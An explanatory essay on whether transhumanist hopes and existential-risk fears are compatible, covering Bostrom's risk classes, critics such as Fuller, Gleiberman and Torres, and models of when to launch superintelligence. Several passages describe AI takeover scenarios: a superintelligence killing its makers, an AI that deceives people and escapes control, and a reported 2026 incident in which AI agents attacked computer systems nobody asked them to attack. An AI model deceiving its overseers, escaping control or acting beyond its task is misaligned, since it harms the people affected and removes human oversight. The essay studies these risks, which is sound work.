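# Hope for radical technological change and fear of existential risk: whether they are compatible, and how to judge strange future beings

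## What do transhumanists hope for, and what is an existential risk?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of permanently and drastically losing the potential for a good future. Some of the writers who did most to spread transhumanism also did most to define existential risk, and they expected the gravest dangers to come from the same technologies they placed their hopes in.

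The following case shows why it is difficult both to hope for radical technological change and to fear existential risk. Suppose that some centuries from now the inhabitants of Earth are healthy, happy and far more intelligent than anyone alive today. They descend from present people, or from machines that present people built, but have very little in common with present people. They have no families or music, and they spend their lives on pursuits for which no human language has a word. One observer considers this a triumph because disease and misery are gone and intelligence has increased, while another considers it a disaster because nearly everything that people now love has vanished and nobody remains who would miss it. Even if the two observers agree on every fact about this future, they disagree about what made the human future worth having, and perhaps about how far anyone can judge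 minds so unlike their own.

### The transhumanist hope

Max More, a British-born philosopher who had moved to California, gave the first definition of transhumanism in the modern sense. He and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought*. "Extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) uses the word to mean the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. He sets out seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, an essay from the movement's main organisation, Humanity+, describes More's document as the first comprehensive and explicit statement of transhumanism.

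More's principles commit people to values but not to particular technologies. Perpetual progress means seeking an open-ended lifespan and refusing to accept a limit merely because it is natural. More describes present humans as "a transitional stage between our animal heritage and our posthuman future". The principle of an open society is that people should experiment on themselves and in voluntary groups, and that nobody should plan the future centrally or impose a finished utopia on others. An earlier version of the principles had a more libertarian flavour and listed "spontaneous order" instead of an open society.

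In early 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later became Humanity+. They wanted an organisation open to transhumanists of all political views, and a more academically respectable movement without the cultishness that some critics had seen in its earlier gatherings. Pearce's own proposal resembles the happy half of the opening case. He wants to abolish suffering in humans and other animals by redesigning their nervous systems, so that "gradients of bliss" would motivate them as pleasure and pain do now.

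Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, objected that futurologists and politicians both treat the human condition as a constant, in which tools, wealth and culture may change but human nature does not. Without that assumption, the range of possible futures widens to include much better and much worse outcomes, so the hope and the fear both rested from the start on the premise that human nature can change. In the text of the essay reposted as *What is transhumanism* (2013), the possibilities run from unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life, and the future looks "very weird - but perhaps very wonderful".

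In an April 1998 mailing list message headed *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom gave a shorter formula for everyday conversation, describing transhumanism as the philosophy that "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". The "can" is a claim about feasibility and the "should" is a claim about value, but neither is a prediction that things will go well. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), in the revised text that Humanity+ adopted in 2009, affirms that some possible scenarios lead to wonderful enhanced conditions, while some realistic ones lead to the loss of most or all of what people hold valuable. It lists reducing existential risks among the urgent priorities. *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2014) includes the study of the dangers in its definition of "transhumanism", alongside the affirmation that radical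 improvement is possible and desirable, so a person who spends a whole career on the dangers can be a transhumanist by that definition.

A posthuman, in the broad sense, is a being descended from humans or made by them whose capacities or nature lie far outside the present human range. Posthumanism, according to an EBSCO reference article, is a different idea, a family of philosophical positions that question the boundaries between humans, animals, nature and machines. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2003) mainly describes posthumans as enhanced humans, with much longer lives, stronger intellects, steadier moods and perhaps new senses such as sonar. Some might be uploads, which are minds that run on a computer after the detailed processes of a particular brain have been copied. Bostrom suggests that just as chimpanzees cannot grasp human philosophy or the complexities of human society,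 present people may lack any realistic sense of what a posthuman life would be like.

Bostrom uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis to explain why people might want a posthuman life they cannot imagine. Lewis holds that a person's values are exactly the things they would want to want if they were perfectly acquainted with them and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, a posthuman way of living may already be a value for people who cannot yet appreciate it, and exploring it would serve the ideals they have now. This partly answers the second observer in the opening case, because the beings' strangeness does not prove that they have lost what matters. But it gives the first observer less support than it may seem to, because the theory allows that some posthuman values are also ours but leaves open whether any particular posthumans hold those values.

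### Bostrom's definition of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Terminal harm includes death, but also survival in a state so crippled that the victims lose most of their potential to live as they aspire to. Life imprisonment is one of the personal examples. Bostrom therefore defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its ...".

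The second half of the definition includes catastrophes that leave many people, or many posthumans, alive. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, named partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

A bang is the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, whether accidental or deliberate. Bostrom listed the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, in which someone releases microscopic robots that copy themselves and consume the biosphere. Another bang is a badly programmed superintelligence. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning the solar system into a giant calculator.

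In a crunch, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. For example, industrial civilisation might use up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. If a war then destroyed its technology, the survivors could never rebuild it. Or a stable world government might halt technological progress for good, somewhat as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

A shriek is a posthuman future that realizes only an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagines an uploaded person who repeatedly uses their growing intelligence to make themselves more intelligent, and gains enough power to stop everyone else from doing the same. The posthuman world then reflects the preferences of that one selfish person.

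The whimper is slower, and it bears most closely on the opening case. A posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts until the things people value have disappeared or survive only in traces. In Bostrom's account, uploads and machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than animals. Some would devote part of their resources to "hobbies", meaning any activity that brings no competitive advantage, and those that devoted nothing to hobbies would outcompete them. Unless near-perfect enforcement of property rights protected the hobbyists, they would eventually die out, and the activities that remained might not include play, art or even consciousness. Preventing this might take a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government, that could shift the competition in the hobbyists' favour. Bostrom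 presents this reasoning as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof, but it at least shows how a future full of capable agents could still be a loss.

A peaceful world of contented farmers who never developed advanced technology, and never could, would count as the victim of an existential disaster. Readers from outside the movement may find this startling, but Bostrom accepts it. Failing to develop technological civilisation is itself a crunch, of the kind labelled "technological arrest", so without technology there is no chance of avoiding existential disaster. With technology there is some chance, even though it also creates the greatest risks. Bostrom concedes that this conclusion follows from the definition. To show that the farmers have missed anything, one also needs the premise, supplied by the transhumanist hope, that the posthuman possibilities closed to them were worth a great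 deal.

Bostrom also considers whether delay alone could count as an existential risk. Many people now alive want to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, then a smooth transition that came eighty years late would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died first. Bostrom leaves open whether a desirable future must include them, calling this a profound problem about value. One member of the movement, the sociologist Steve Fuller, found the concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist" in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

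### Later definitions, and existential hope

A decade later, Bostrom revised the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk now threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for "desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" are new. If a civilisation fulfils much of its potential and then dies out when the universe runs out of usable energy, Bostrom calls that an existential success rather than a catastrophe.

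The four classes also changed, to human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, and they are now measured against "technological maturity" instead of posthumanity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Extinction and stagnation correspond roughly to bangs and crunches. Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way, includes the shrieks and the evolutionary drift previously classed as a whimper. Subsequent ruination covers good beginnings that later go wrong, for example through an attack by hostile extraterrestrials.

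In the 2013 article, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*, since there is no reason to think that a biological species boundary matches what people have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they no longer belonged to the species, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Permanently ruling out any such change might itself be a catastrophe. This favours the first observer, but two of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation favour the second. In one, machines without consciousness replace biological minds, and the future is rich but "in a relevant sense uninhabited". In the other, vast numbers of very happy minds exist, but the future lacks some other crucial ingredient of a maximally valuable one, which Bostrom does not name. A future with happiness, intelligence or both could therefore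 still count as an existential catastrophe.

Whether it does escape depends on a judgement of value, as Bostrom acknowledges. In principle, an observer with no moral views could tell whether extinction or stagnation had occurred, because their criteria are purely descriptive, but the criteria for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are not. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, humanity would still face one serious existential risk, that of choosing a dismally flawed future that looked like the best one at the time. So the two observers cannot use the definition to settle their quarrel, because they would have to settle it before they could apply the definition.

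In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, so the word is less narrow than it sounds beside Bostrom's phrase. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's reason for focusing on humanity. He says humans are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons and can examine the world and decide to do what is best, and if they fail, that capacity disappears.

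Bostrom and Ord therefore define humanity by different tests. Bostrom requires intelligence, in the sense of a capacity for language, science, technology and cumulative culture, while Ord requires responsiveness to moral reasons. In most imaginable futures the two tests pick out the same beings, but they give different results for highly capable machines that no moral argument could move. Such machines would belong to Bostrom's "humanity", so their takeover would be a flawed realisation and not an extinction. On Ord's account they apparently would not belong, and humanity's potential would have been lost with the last beings able to act on moral reasons. The outcome would be bad on either account. For the beings of the opening case, the question is then whether they can still ask what they ought to do.

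The forum post notes that if humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth, that species would be Earth-originating intelligent life but not descended from us. The post therefore refers to the potential of humanity or its "descendants" to bring about morally valuable outcomes, rather than that of Earth-originating intelligent life. Under this wording, an existential catastrophe need not destroy all potential for value in the universe, because unrelated moral agents might exist elsewhere or arise later.

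All these definitions treat potential as something a civilisation either keeps or loses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had already identified a problem with this in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth but leaves a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the concept excludes the kind of event it was meant to cover. If it is one, and people later escape, then a loss that was supposed to be permanent was not. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the total value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

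Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 1, and the chance of escaping the regime is one in twenty. The regime's takeover is one catastrophe, because it lowers expected value from 100 to about 6 (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1). If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe, because expected value falls from about 6 to 1. If people do escape, expected value rises from about 6 to 100.

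Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a leap a "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. The origin of life on Earth was probably one. They call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe "existential hope", and recommend pursuing it as well as averting particular threats, by steering towards a world that is well prepared for whatever obstacles come. They admit that Bostrom's definition already contains this lesson in a sense, because it compares the actual future with the best that humanity could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks how useful the notion would be in practice. It is at least a useful reminder that hope and risk are measured on the same scale of value. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord define "value" as whatever we care about and want in the world,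 and the observers in the opening case would disagree about what that is.

People often use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, notes that existential risk also covers irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but uses the two terms interchangeably for its own purposes. This shorthand does little harm in a survey of asteroids and pandemics, but it would be a poor guide to a future in which there is no extinction and people disagree about what the survivors have become.

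### Three optimisms and three pessimisms

*From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* describes transhumanist pictures of the posthuman that range from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" are too coarse for the writers behind these pictures, because each label covers at least three separate beliefs.

An optimist may believe that the future will be good. Max More comes close to this when he forecasts that the coming decades will bring enormous changes, "transforming our lives for the better". His "practical optimism" is mostly an attitude, a readiness to act on positive expectations rather than blind faith or gloom, but it includes an optimistic view of the future.

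Conditional optimism is the belief that the future can be extremely good if certain dangers are avoided, however likely or unlikely that is. Ord writes that human history is just beginning "if all goes well", and in a Future of Life Institute podcast about his book *The Precipice*, he said he was "really optimistic about the future we could have if only we survive". He also puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. Bostrom denies that transhumanism entails technological optimism. He accepts that it is optimistic only in the sense of preferring to do something about a problem rather than complain, without an inflated belief in the chance of success.

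The third kind of optimism is the policy view that development should go faster. More, for example, wants to speed up progress. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* argues for haste from the principle that everyone should have the opportunity to become posthuman. About 150,000 people die every day without that opportunity, so, other things being equal, sooner is better. But other things are often not equal, and Bostrom makes global security the most fundamental requirement of the project. In the 2002 paper he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. A person can hold any one of the three beliefs without the others. Someone certain of a good outcome might see no hurry, and someone who doubts it might still want defensive technologies quickly.

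A person can likewise hold one form of pessimism without another. The most familiar form is the belief that catastrophe is likely. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. The 2013 article reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question, but warns that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. Another form is alarm, the judgement that a prospect is bad and likely enough to justify action to prevent it. Alarm does not require such high probabilities. Bostrom held that even 1 per cent would merit very serious attention, given the stakes.

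Another kind of pessimist expects future minds to be worthless, either because they will feel nothing or because they will care about nothing that matters. Someone can believe this and still be completely confident that civilisation will survive and grow. Bostrom describes one route to such a future, the evolutionary whimper, but he presents it as a danger to avert, which is different from presuming that minds unlike ours will have no value.

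The last and deepest form of pessimism holds that existence itself is bad. Bostrom cites Silenus, who in Greek myth told King Midas that it is better not to exist, and the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who argued for a similar conclusion. If they were right, Bostrom wrote in 2002, humanity's voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster, and his definition of a bang rests on the unstated assumption that they were wrong. His 2013 definition drops that assumption. It counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe without requiring that it be bad all things considered, so a follower of Schopenhauer could accept the definition and still welcome extinction.

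## Can one hope for radical technological change and fear extinction from it?

A person can hope for radical technological change and fear extinction from it without contradiction, as long as the hope is conditional. Some transhumanists see a conflict because they think dwelling on extinction betrays the movement's spirit, and some of the movement's opponents see one because they suspect the warnings help to sell the technology. Both groups have noticed something true about how transhumanists write.

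### Threat or opportunity

In the IEET essay, Fuller complains that Bostrom treats risk as a threat when a transhumanist should treat it as an opportunity. He calls Bostrom's attitude precautionary because it puts preventing the worst outcomes first, and he prefers a "proactionary" attitude, which focuses on what a radical change would make possible. His model is Herman Kahn, the RAND Corporation strategist who inspired the film character Dr Strangelove. Kahn planned for life after a nuclear war, and Fuller credits such planning with innovations that ordinary politics would have blocked. The internet, for example, arose partly from the US Defense Department's wish to keep scientists in contact during an attack. The war never came, so people benefited from the preparations without suffering the disaster.

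Only survivors benefit in this story. Fuller thinks a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, and he may be right. But a war from which civilisation recovers is not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, so the two men are mostly discussing different events. Fuller also accuses Bostrom of refusing to consider that being human might not require the body of *Homo sapiens*. But Bostrom's 2013 article extends "humanity" to all intelligent life that began on Earth.

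Another of Fuller's claims does separate them. He thinks people's success in facing such upheavals depends largely on whether they, or the next generation, change their values enough to see the result as positive. By that standard, almost any future with contented inhabitants is a success, including several that Bostrom classes as shrieks and whimpers.

Max More made a related case about AI in 2023, in an article setting "existential opportunity" against existential risk. David Wood, another transhumanist, replied in *The rise of AI* (2023) that More seemed to leave humanity only two choices, to stop developing advanced AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. Wood compared humanity to travellers who see mountains beyond a dangerous river. They can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a place to build a bridge.

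More and Wood also disagree about the size of the risk. More uses the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that a catastrophic AI would have to meet, including that it can act in the world, deceives people, improves itself and escapes control. He multiplies their probabilities and gets a very small number. If each condition had a 50 per cent chance, the product would be 0.4 per cent. Wood objects that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways, through hacking, design flaws, unexpected surroundings or interactions with other AIs, so the probabilities should be added. Ten independent ways, each with a probability of 1 per cent, give a total risk of nearly 10 per cent.

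The probabilities of the conditions within a single route to catastrophe multiply, while the risks of separate routes accumulate. Wood too expects a catastrophe to need several adverse developments at once. But multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities understates the risk if they tend to occur together, as deception and escape from control probably would. If the first of the eight conditions has a 50 per cent chance and each of the others has a 90 per cent chance given those before it, the chance of all eight is 24 per cent. The length of More's list is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

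More's other worry is that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error, so people learn less and miss out on benefits they could have had. Wood accepts this where mistakes cause only local harm, since people can learn from them, but rejects it where a mistake could cause global ruin. This distinction is also a reply to Fuller, because the proactionary method works only if people survive their mistakes and can learn from them.

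### Does the warning protect the programme?

Critics outside the movement read the same writings with more suspicion. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her central idea is inoculation, a term from rhetoric for admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. On her account, transhumanists found in the late 1990s that unrestrained techno-optimism and radical libertarianism had become liabilities. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised them to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the technologies safe and fairly distributed. Gleiberman thinks the talk of existential risk also served to protect transhumanism from attack, since the people who warned about these technologies kept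 advocating them.

The chronology only partly fits this story, since Bostrom was already naming extinction as a possibility in 1998, four years before Hughes gave his advice. Even if transhumanists did gain respectability by talking about danger, the danger could still be real. Gleiberman says she shares the concern about emerging technologies, but she objects to the reasons behind Bostrom's version of it and to what he leaves off the agenda.

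Her argument about the definition's effect is stronger. Anyone who adopts the definition rules out permanent abstention from advanced technology as a safe choice, and Bostrom has said that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". *Democratising Risk* describes a "techno-utopian approach" that combines the same assumptions with an overwhelming moral duty to bring about the posthuman future. Not every writer on existential risk accepts all of this. Someone who only wants people not to die out needs none of it, but should say "extinction" rather than "existential risk", because the second term includes the transhumanist hope.

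Gleiberman also finds a tension in Bostrom's claim that superintelligent AI "will happen" unless a cataclysm comes first. If it is inevitable, there is no reason to fear that humanity will choose never to build it. Bostrom can consistently think that abstention is both unlikely and bad. But in debate, someone who claims inevitability avoids the harder task of persuading non-transhumanists that abstention would be bad.

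The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru have extended the accusation to a family of outlooks they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that people will soon create superhuman intelligence), cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly in ethics). Ozy Brennan grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, that the label can help a confused outsider. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the rationalist community, wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects the technology to wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen says that people who delay AI have blood on their hands. Their disagreement makes sense only given assumptions that most people do not share, such as that human minds are nothing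 special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

Brennan objects that Torres treats these common premises as one creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Yudkowsky and Andreessen reach opposite policy conclusions from the premises they share. So the acronym helps explain why so much of the hope and fear comes from the same circles, but it cannot show that the two conflict. Brennan also argues that the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is factual, because anyone who thought AI might cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it more than about climate change. This is only partly right, because Torres also objects to the longtermist claim that the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be the trillions of people never born, and no forecast could settle that disagreement.

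### What consistency requires

Suppose that radical technological change has an 80 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 100, failure means ruin and is worth 0, and the status quo is worth 10. Going ahead then has an expected value of 80 (0.8 × 100), eight times that of the status quo, and each percentage point of probability moved from ruin to success adds 1. A person who accepts these numbers should prefer going ahead to keeping the status quo for ever, and should also accept any loss smaller than 1 to reduce the risk of ruin by one percentage point.

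The more people hope to gain from a technology, the more reason they have to fear extinction from it. If success were worth 20, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth 0.2, and if success were worth 1,000, it would be worth 10. This is why those most worried about AI also think, as VICE's *The divide between people who hate and love artificial intelligence* observed, that a friendly superintelligence could be "incredibly positive".

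Believing that things will surely go well is incompatible with fearing extinction. If the chance of success is 100 per cent, there is no risk to reduce, so precautions are pointless. Someone who says things will surely go well because people will take precautions is expressing conditional optimism more confidently, since the good outcome still depends on those precautions.

With these values, going ahead is better than standing still whenever the chance of success exceeds 10 per cent, so a person could think ruin 85 per cent likely and still favour the attempt. Many people would refuse to risk everyone's life at such odds, whatever the expected value, and logic does not require them to accept. The comparison also omits Wood's recommended option of spending time improving the odds first.

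Making success more valuable also raises the expected value. At an 80 per cent chance of success, raising the value of success from 100 to 110 adds 8, as much as removing eight percentage points of risk. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi use this kind of consideration against Bostrom's rule of making the reduction of existential risk the overwhelming priority. They argue that the rule depends on treating most futures as either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. If many futures lie between those extremes, people can do a great deal of good by improving the values and institutions that might become fixed this century, even without changing the chance of survival.

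### Enhancement without optimism

A person can also support transhumanism while being pessimistic about the future. In "Ship of Fools" (2009), the philosopher Mark Walker discusses the danger that biotechnology will let more and more people do ever greater harm. In a passage reproduced in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, he concedes that creating posthumans may be "a very dangerous social experiment", but he thinks not trying is even more dangerous, because a future with only humans in it will very probably end in extinction.

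Walker reaches this conclusion by comparing three policies. The first, relinquishment, would mean destroying the tools and knowledge of genetic engineering everywhere. He expects it to fail as Prohibition failed in the United States, where people already knew how to brew and had the equipment. The second, which he calls "steady as she goes", is to keep developing technology but leave human nature alone. This does nothing about dual use, the fact that a technique developed for peaceful purposes can also be used to end civilisation. The third is to create beings "smarter and more virtuous than we are", who he thinks would be the best candidates to lead civilisation through the danger. He doubts that they would add much to the danger, since humans have already almost reached the limit of their capacity for evil.

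The reply in The New Atlantis calls Walker's argument close to a tautology, because it amounts to saying that if the project produces wiser and better beings, they will do wiser and better things. It adds that posthumans might replace human civilisation, and that Walker fails to imagine how much worse evil could become. The first objection is the most serious, because Walker needs some estimate of how often an attempt to engineer virtue would succeed, and intelligence without virtue would make the problem worse. Timing is also a problem, since a genetically enhanced child takes about two decades to grow up, and the biological weapons that Walker fears might be used before then.

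Philippe Verdoux's *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009) went further and rejected the idea of progress itself. Émile Torres, who later co-authored the TESCREAL charge, was then publishing under the name Verdoux. Torres's *Rational Capitulationism* (2009), a summary for the IEET, presented the paper as Torres's own.

Verdoux argues that technology has made survival less likely. Before 1945 there were only one or two kinds of existential risk, chiefly comets and asteroids, whereas Bostrom's 2002 paper lists 23. Verdoux also cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave intelligent life an even chance of surviving the century. If dangerous technologies develop exponentially, the dangers may too, until an "existential risk singularity" makes self-destruction virtually certain. The count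 is weak evidence, because it depends on how finely Bostrom divided his list, and four of the 23 are labelled "something unforeseen". Verdoux admits that the expert estimates may suffer from publication bias, since people who think the threat is severe are more likely to write books about it.

Another argument, from Verdoux, is that transhumanists tell the history of technology by counting the problems that inventions solve, without considering whether earlier inventions caused them. Suppose engineers one day build police robots to stop runaway microscopic machines from eating the biosphere. Admirers will call this a great advance, yet it will only restore the security people have now, when no such machines exist.

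Verdoux then uses anthropology to question a comparison made by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technological progress to keep accelerating. Kurzweil contrasts modern comfort with the short, disease-ridden lives of a few centuries ago. But the anthropologist Mark Cohen thinks that European city dwellers between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the sickest and worst-fed people in history. On Cohen's evidence, human health declined after the invention of farming and recovered only in the mid-twentieth century, mainly for the affluent. Kurzweil's comparison therefore overstates progress, because it starts from a low point that civilisation itself had produced.

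Verdoux argues that the transhumanist programme would raise the probability of self-annihilation, but that every alternative would almost certainly raise it more. Banning whole fields of research would drive the work underground, into the hands of amateurs. Banning only the modification of humans would also drive work underground, and would leave the dangers of other new technologies untouched. Returning to hunting and gathering would kill a large part of the present population, because the Earth could not support so many people that way. Transhumanism might even help, since people with enhanced minds would understand the new dangers better.

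The transhumanist writer Simon Young told Verdoux that a pessimistic transhumanist was "a contradiction in terms". Verdoux refuted this by arguing that a person needs only to rank enhancement above the alternatives to choose it. If humanity had a 40 per cent chance of survival with enhancement and 30 per cent without it, a person could expect disaster and still choose enhancement. Torres, who held this attitude tentatively, called it "practical optimism" combined with "theoretical pessimism".

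Verdoux gives no estimates to support the ranking, so it may not be correct. The argument works by elimination, and it is weaker because its list of alternatives omits slow development under strict regulation. Enhanced minds might also build weapons as readily as defences.

### How long to wait

People who agree that humanity should eventually go ahead can still disagree sharply about when. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculates what delay would lose if the value of the future depends on how many worthwhile lives it contains. In a passage quoted by Gleiberman, he estimates that colonising the local supercluster of galaxies one second earlier would bring about more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. Bostrom still concludes that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk first, second, third and fourth, ahead of speed.

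The reason is the length of the future. Suppose that it lasts a billion years, that value accrues evenly, and that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching it. Raising that chance to 81 per cent would justify a delay of up to about 12 million years, since 81 per cent of the remaining 988 million years is about 80 per cent of a billion. Such a delay would lose an enormous number of lives, but only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. This assumes that surviving the present danger secures the long future, which would be false if similar dangers kept returning.

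Nobody alive today could wait 12 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The condition is ageing and disease, which superintelligence might cure.

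Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have on average about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain, and if success added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

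An average over lifespans ignores much of what people care about. By the same calculation, a treatment that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and give the other four 1,400 years each would be worthwhile, since 4 per cent of 1,400 is 56. Most people would call that treatment monstrous. Bostrom partly addresses this in a later model by assuming that each extra year matters less the longer a life already is. This makes the recommended policy only somewhat more cautious.

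In the more realistic models, people can postpone the launch while safety research lowers the risk, but some people who would have lived to benefit die during the wait. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once, and when it is higher, the best wait is typically less than ten years. Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch, because fast research soon removes most of the risk it can and slow research lowers the risk too little to justify waiting. The longest waits are best when research moves at an intermediate speed. If the risk is extreme and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

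These models probably exaggerate the harm of a short wait, because they assume that everyone has the same 1 in 40 risk of dying in each year before the launch. On that assumption, if the launch has an 80 per cent chance of success, a year's wait must raise that chance by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. But Bostrom now counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's population. The actual rate is lower than the models assume because most people are unlikely to die for many years. At that rate, an improvement of about 0.6 points would be enough.

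Bostrom then distinguishes the years before a superintelligent system exists from the period between its creation and its deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system becomes available, when researchers can test it directly. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Good treatments for ageing could justify much longer delays, because people could then expect to survive the wait. Other things being equal, people who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

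This analysis does not contradict the 2003 paper, because the two answer different questions. With an 80 per cent chance of success, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of millions of years to a utilitarian who counts all future lives, but only about half a year to the existing people in Bostrom's model. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles on artificial general intelligence than would be rational for humanity as a whole. In an introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that his results do not show which timing would be best all things considered. A reply in the forum discussion describes the person-affecting view as perhaps one caucus in a "moral parliament",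 where several ethical theories share the decision.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading fairly describes what Bostrom recommends for the years before the system exists, though Bostrom also wants a pause before deployment and warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom also accuses Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of accelerationism.

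### Building it while warning about it

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He had personal reasons for urgency, since his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But he had come to think that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

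He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's models rest on a similar idea, that extra time is most valuable when researchers have a system worth testing.

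The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), is conditionally optimistic. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In the worked example, this means that people can change the 80 per cent. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

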